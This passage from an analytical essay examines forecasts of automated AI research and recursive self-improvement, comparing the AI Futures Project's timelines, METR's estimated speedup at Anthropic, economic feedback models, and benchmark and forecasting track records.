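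The answers to such a survey might be hard to interpret. With equal weights in the CES formula, doubling the researchers alone raises output by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2, and few managers could reliably tell those apart. A tenfold increase would make the difference much clearer, because output would rise to 1.8 times its original level in the first case and 4.3 times in the second. AI companies may soon experience changes that large. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

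## What this means for forecasts of automated AI research and recursive improvement

Forecasts of AI that improves its own successors often treat three events as one. AI may do most of the tasks in AI research while people still lead it. It may become good enough to replace the best human researchers. And each improvement in AI may begin to bring the next one sooner. These events could happen years apart, and different kinds of human work could delay them.

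### What could delay each event

AI already does many research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports uneven results for OpenAI's agents. Without help, they completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They passed 79% of the tests on checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a finished model. People could slow research at this stage if they cannot describe tasks and review results fast enough.

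A company could automate most tasks and still depend on the judgement of a few people to choose problems and decide which ideas deserve a large training run. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, therefore uses a stricter milestone called the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). A company reaches it roughly when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best researchers without AI. This kind of judgement is the human input most likely to delay that milestone.

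Recursive improvement depends on whether the scarce inputs grow along with AI. It could begin before AI replaces the best researchers, if AI makes them productive enough. Even after AI replaces them, it might not begin if thousands of excellent AI researchers had to wait for the same computing power.

People may also choose to keep some of the work, and better AI would not remove that share. OpenAI says its staff still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that on 12 September Dario Amodei urged the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up.

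### The feedback condition

Economists use a simple equation for growth that depends on research. Applied to AI, it is:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is AI capability, which we can think of as the amount of useful work AI does on a fixed set of chips. R is research input, including thinking and experiments. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to extra research input. It is below one if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as AI gets better.

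Since AI does some of the research, R rises with A. If R grows as A^ε, then ε (epsilon) is roughly the percentage by which research input rises when capability rises by 1%. Putting this into the equation gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(ελ − β)

Progress accelerates only if ελ is greater than β. If λ/β is 1.5, then ε must exceed two thirds. The table is for λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, which have that ratio, with a first doubling of capability that takes 12 months.

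| ε | Time for the fifth doubling |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 months |
| 0.7 | 11.4 months |
| 0.67 | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 15.8 months |
| 0 | 36.4 months |

Two published assumptions, neither based on measurements of AI research, lead to opposite forecasts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, gives thinking an exponent of 0.7 in research. With physical inputs held fixed, that makes ε about 0.7, just enough for a slight acceleration. Cotra's square-root rule weights researchers' labour and experiment computing equally, which makes ε 0.5, so progress would slow unless companies kept adding chips.

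The ratio λ/β is uncertain too. If it were 3, progress would accelerate at any ε above a third. If it were below 1, even full automation would not accelerate progress unless research input grew faster than capability.

A fixed human input that machines cannot replace pushes ε down over time. Suppose machine work has a weight of 0.9 in the CES formula and human judgement has 0.1, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. At the start, ε is 0.9 and progress speeds up. Once machine work has grown 4.5-fold, ε has fallen to two thirds and the acceleration stops. At tenfold growth, ε is 0.47. A small human share may therefore allow an acceleration to start but end it after machine work has doubled a little over twice. The acceleration would last longer if AI learned to supply the judgement before then.

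For the same reason, a rise in the pace of progress does not show that the condition holds. If every researcher received a better assistant once, research would speed up, but the gain would fade as improvements became harder to find. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is compatible with the condition holding or failing. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year. However, outsiders have little evidence with which to judge that finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out.

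### The AI Futures Project's dates

In the AI Futures Project's model, AI automates coding first and then research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The research taste parameter therefore represents most of the human judgement in the forecast. None of the model's main milestones concerns data curation, so a shortage of data would appear only indirectly, as slower growth in AI's abilities.

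The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed considerably as it revised its assumptions. Its coding milestone, the Automated Coder, is reached when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The model had relied on METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that AI can complete. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

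In August they added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtract one from the speedup, because a speedup of one means no help, and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. A programmer who works 1.5 times as fast has a remainder of 0.5. After one doubling the speedup is 2, after two it is 3, and after three it is 5. They then have to estimate the speedup that full automation of coding would bring.

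METR's report on Anthropic led to a much larger revision in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. They then estimate in several ways when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive.

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
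| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speedup gained per point of measured capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of their own speedup | Mid-2028 |

In the first two rows, the full model gives a date five to seven months earlier than the simple trend, partly because most of its matching runs start with higher research taste. In the median run, AI already had the taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. The full model also lets automation speed up later progress, which the simple trend does not. When the forecasters kept only runs that also matched a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, the dates moved later, because most runs that reached 1.7 in November had been growing faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over those months.

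All the update's forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

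The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, since several use Anthropic's data or METR's estimate. If METR's estimate is too high, most of the dates are too early. METR would not have been surprised by any speedup between 1.3x and 3x.

The 1.7-fold speedup was also a surprise. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was wrong, and they looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. A gap this large could also mean that the measurement is wrong.

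Others who accept most of the evidence expect later dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, but it describes a system that works under human supervision, which is a less demanding goal than a Superhuman AI Researcher.

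### Did AI cause the speedup?

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely confirmed METR's findings but became less comfortable with them after more thought. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but it did not rule out faster growth in the compute researchers use for experiments. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling the growth of experiment compute would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

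Tadepalli thinks Anthropic very probably added experiment computing faster than usual. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. If Anthropic did, AI's help and the extra chips may have contributed about equally. This matters for the feedback condition because a company has to buy the chips and cannot keep doubling its purchases just because its software has improved.

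It is also unclear how much AI raises researchers' productivity. Redwood Research measures this gain as "serial labor acceleration". A value of 4 means that AI helps a company as much as having its technical staff do all their work four times as fast. Tadepalli earlier showed that a value of 7 would account for an overall speedup of about 1.6. But in the same model, a company with a value of 7 would rather fire 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its experiment computing, than give up leading AI models. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either statement.

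When OpenAI surveyed its researchers, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing, to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a serial labour acceleration of about 1.3 and an overall speedup of only 1.10 to 1.12. These figures probably understate the total gain from AI, since the comparison was with an older model rather than with no AI. Tadepalli also expects the true gain to be somewhat higher.

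Another reason for doubt is that Google DeepMind's newest models caught up with its rivals' in public tests, although its published results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If AI assistance already determined which company leads, the company with the most of it should have pulled ahead. The gap between unreleased models could still be wide.

Tadepalli's broadest objection concerns the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that beats experts in every field. The AI Futures Project treats this step as more AI research. Sceptics think it needs data from outside AI research, such as examples of good work in law or medicine, which a fast research team cannot produce alone. Tadepalli finds the sceptics' view plausible but is undecided, and notes that METR's report contains no evidence on the question.

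### Forethought and Epoch AI

Forethought is more optimistic that AI can overcome a shortage of data, and expects a shortage to slow an acceleration but probably not prevent it. Much of its other work is about whether better software alone could start an acceleration with the number of chips fixed. Lifland and colleagues report that in a simple model by Tom Davidson, a Forethought researcher, superintelligence arrives in about a year if software progress is self-reinforcing.

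The answer depends on ε and λ/β. In that scenario AI supplies the thinking, so the remaining obstacles are experiments and any human work AI cannot take over. If extra thinking can replace experiments fairly easily, ε stays close to one. If each new method has to be tested in a huge training run, ε falls as the number of researchers grows while computing power stays fixed. Davidson's work on methods that only show their value at large scale addresses the second possibility.

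Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, published an economic model called GATE in 2025. In the model, the share of tasks that AI can do depends on effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the software. Automation raises output, which helps pay for more chips, and these automate more tasks. Humans do the remaining tasks. The key assumption is how much effective compute it would take to automate every task. Full automation comes later if that requirement is higher or if investment in chips is slower.

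In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work across the economy, with comparatively little from research. They thought research jobs required such varied skills that an AI with all of them could do most other jobs too. If they are right, AI will not be able to replace a company's best researchers until it can replace many other workers, or is close to doing so. AI's progress since then has been more uneven than their argument suggests, with much larger gains in coding and mathematics than in most office work, but it has yet to replace researchers entirely.

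| Forecast or model | Where the human share enters | What moves the date later |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Research taste | Lower taste today, or slower growth in it |
| Forethought | ε, the response of research to better AI | Experiments or judgement that thinking cannot replace |
| Epoch AI's GATE | Tasks that AI cannot yet do | More computing needed to automate them |

### Open-ended work and institutions

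In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that the speed of the transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change than on AI's capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

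Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, while others answer that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the second group is right about the bottleneck but should also ask how far computer simulations could replace some tests and how regulators could work differently. Delays caused by rules and habits are therefore partly a matter of choice, unlike the time a drug takes to work.

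This position is partly compatible with the AI Futures Project's forecast, because a company could replace its researchers in 2027 even if hospitals, schools and courts took decades to adapt. The direct disagreement is about AI research itself. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They point out that most tests of progress towards recursive improvement use checkable tasks, so forecasts based on those tests may provide little information about long, messy projects.

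CRUX, a project by Kapoor and colleagues, asks agents to conduct open-ended AI research. In the first round, expert reviewers clearly rejected the leading agents' papers. This result is more recent than Trehan and Chopra's experiments with 2025 models and is consistent with them. But it covers only a few papers, and a rejected paper can be almost good enough or worthless. Reviewers also reject most human submissions to leading AI conferences. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models, and the trend should be more informative than the first result.

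The AI Futures Project could reply that AI can speed up research without writing good papers. Much of the routine work between big ideas has a clear measure of success. But to replace its best researchers, a company would have to rely on AI for the open-ended work too. METR's estimate of a doubled pace applies to "well specified tasks", so it is stronger evidence about routine work than about replacing researchers.

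### Whether evidence from laboratories applies to AI research

The laboratory cases in biology and materials science suggest that when ideas are easy to generate, slow tests soon limit progress. Several causes of that slowness don't apply to AI research. An agent can write an experiment, run it and read the result on the same computer, with no cells to grow or powders to load. The company that builds the agents also owns the code, the chips and the records, so it needs no regulator's permission to run an experiment and can standardise its own data. The company can also make a thousand copies of an agent that has learned a useful skill, whereas each new laboratory scientist needs years of practice.

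Other causes do apply to AI research. Expensive training runs create a queue much like the one for the instrument in DeBardeleben's materials search. In both settings, a score can also fail to measure what people want to know. The A-Lab's software accepted fits that a chemist would have questioned, and Trehan and Chopra's agents continued with a comparison that had become meaningless.

Research judgement may be hard to learn from published work, which seldom explains why an obvious approach failed. Trehan and Chopra quote the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who found GPT-5 Pro too confident in existing methods and attributed this to the lack of such explanations in the literature. The laboratory sciences have the same problem, because many failed experiments are never reported outside the company or group that ran them.

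AI companies are in a better position here because their agents leave detailed logs, and the companies can use their own failures as training data. An agent that has seen 10,000 failed training runs might learn to recognise a bad idea early. It would learn less about the largest runs, where good judgement saves the most, because there have been few of them.

Delays in gathering physical data are therefore a poor guide to AI research, but the difficulty of judging results and the shortage of places for expensive tests apply to it fairly well. If people at AI companies mainly write grading rules that thousands of agents share, their work may be compatible with rapid progress, as the permanent staffing of the weather observing system is. AI research would be more like laboratory work if people had to approve each important experiment.

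### Chips, robots and medicine

Forethought distinguishes an acceleration in software from slower accelerations in chip technology and chip production. New software can run on existing machines the same day, but a better chip design is useful only after a factory has made the chips, and a new factory takes years to build. Software progress could therefore accelerate for some time before hardware caught up, or stop accelerating early because it needed more hardware than existed.

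Robots would eventually reduce the need for people in factories and laboratories, but today's workers and machines have to build them first. The robots also need data on how objects behave when gripped, dropped or spilled. Simulations can provide some of this data, but the A-Lab's jams and broken crucibles show how often ordinary physical problems interrupt automated work.

Medicine would be slower still. The AI Futures Project's TED-AI could automate all white-collar work, but it would not shorten the time that patients must spend on a treatment. If such a system existed on 1 January 2028 and identified an excellent drug candidate that day, and the later stages took 52 months, as they did for rentosertib, the Phase 2a results would come out in May 2032, with Phase 3 still to come. Faster recruitment and publication could save many months, and better animal or computer models might save more,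 but a forecast of superhuman AI research in 2027 would still not imply cures in 2028.

Forecasters also disagree about which milestone their dates refer to. Mowshowitz lists several other possibilities, including the first large effect on the physical world and the point after which people can no longer change what happens. Someone worried about losing control of AI may care most about software progress inside a single company, where the least human work remains, while someone planning a hospital budget needs a date that accounts for factories, trials and regulators.

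### How earlier forecasts turned out

People who doubted fast progress in AI have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months.

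| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
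| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd was more optimistic than most about the two tests, but his forecasts were still far too low. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. Todd put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. OpenAI's agents produced their machine-checked Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026.

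Part of the error came from misreading benchmark scores. Todd explains that on many benchmarks, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so AI can be improving rapidly while its scores are still low. Many forecasters also expected the faster trend that began in 2024 to fade, but it continued.

Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Their forecasts of workplace use were much closer, and most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This fits the view of Kapoor and colleagues that AI's effects lag behind its capabilities. The revenue figures are evidence against a strong version of that view, since customers adopted AI faster than superforecasters expected. However, a company can buy a lot of AI before it has reorganised its work.

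The AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2027*, was slightly too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Yet in the November update, the estimated speedup of AI research is five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI needs less capability to speed up research than the scenario assumed, or the estimate of the speedup is too high.

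Past underestimates of AI progress do not show that the newest forecasts are right. Forecasters who have underestimated progress for two years may now overestimate it, and no one has yet tested a prediction about replacing all the researchers at a company. The record does weaken the common argument that a task must be safe from automation for years because AI does it badly today.

The Remote Labor Index tests integration work better than most benchmarks do. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to measure how well agents do real freelance projects in fields such as design, video and data analysis. Each project comes with a client's brief and files, and evaluators judge whether the agent's result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each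 for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

To succeed, an agent has to open several kinds of file, use different tools and combine the parts into something a client would accept. The best score rose about 16-fold in 13 months, though many people would have said AI could not do this sort of practical work. A forecast that integration work will remain human should include a reason to expect this trend to stop.

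But the client has already done some of the integration by deciding what to order, writing the brief and collecting the files. A scientist who inherits data with undocumented corrections has to find out what is missing, often by asking the people who made the measurements. The index doesn't test whether an agent can do this, or whether it can get a result adopted by an organisation that has to change its routines to use it.

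The index also relies on people to check the work. If a company gave Claude Fable 5.2 a hundred such projects, about 41 would be good enough, but someone would have to look at all hundred to find out which ones. Checking a logo or a short video takes minutes, but checking an analysis used to decide which drug to test or which training run to pay for could take much of the time the agent saved.
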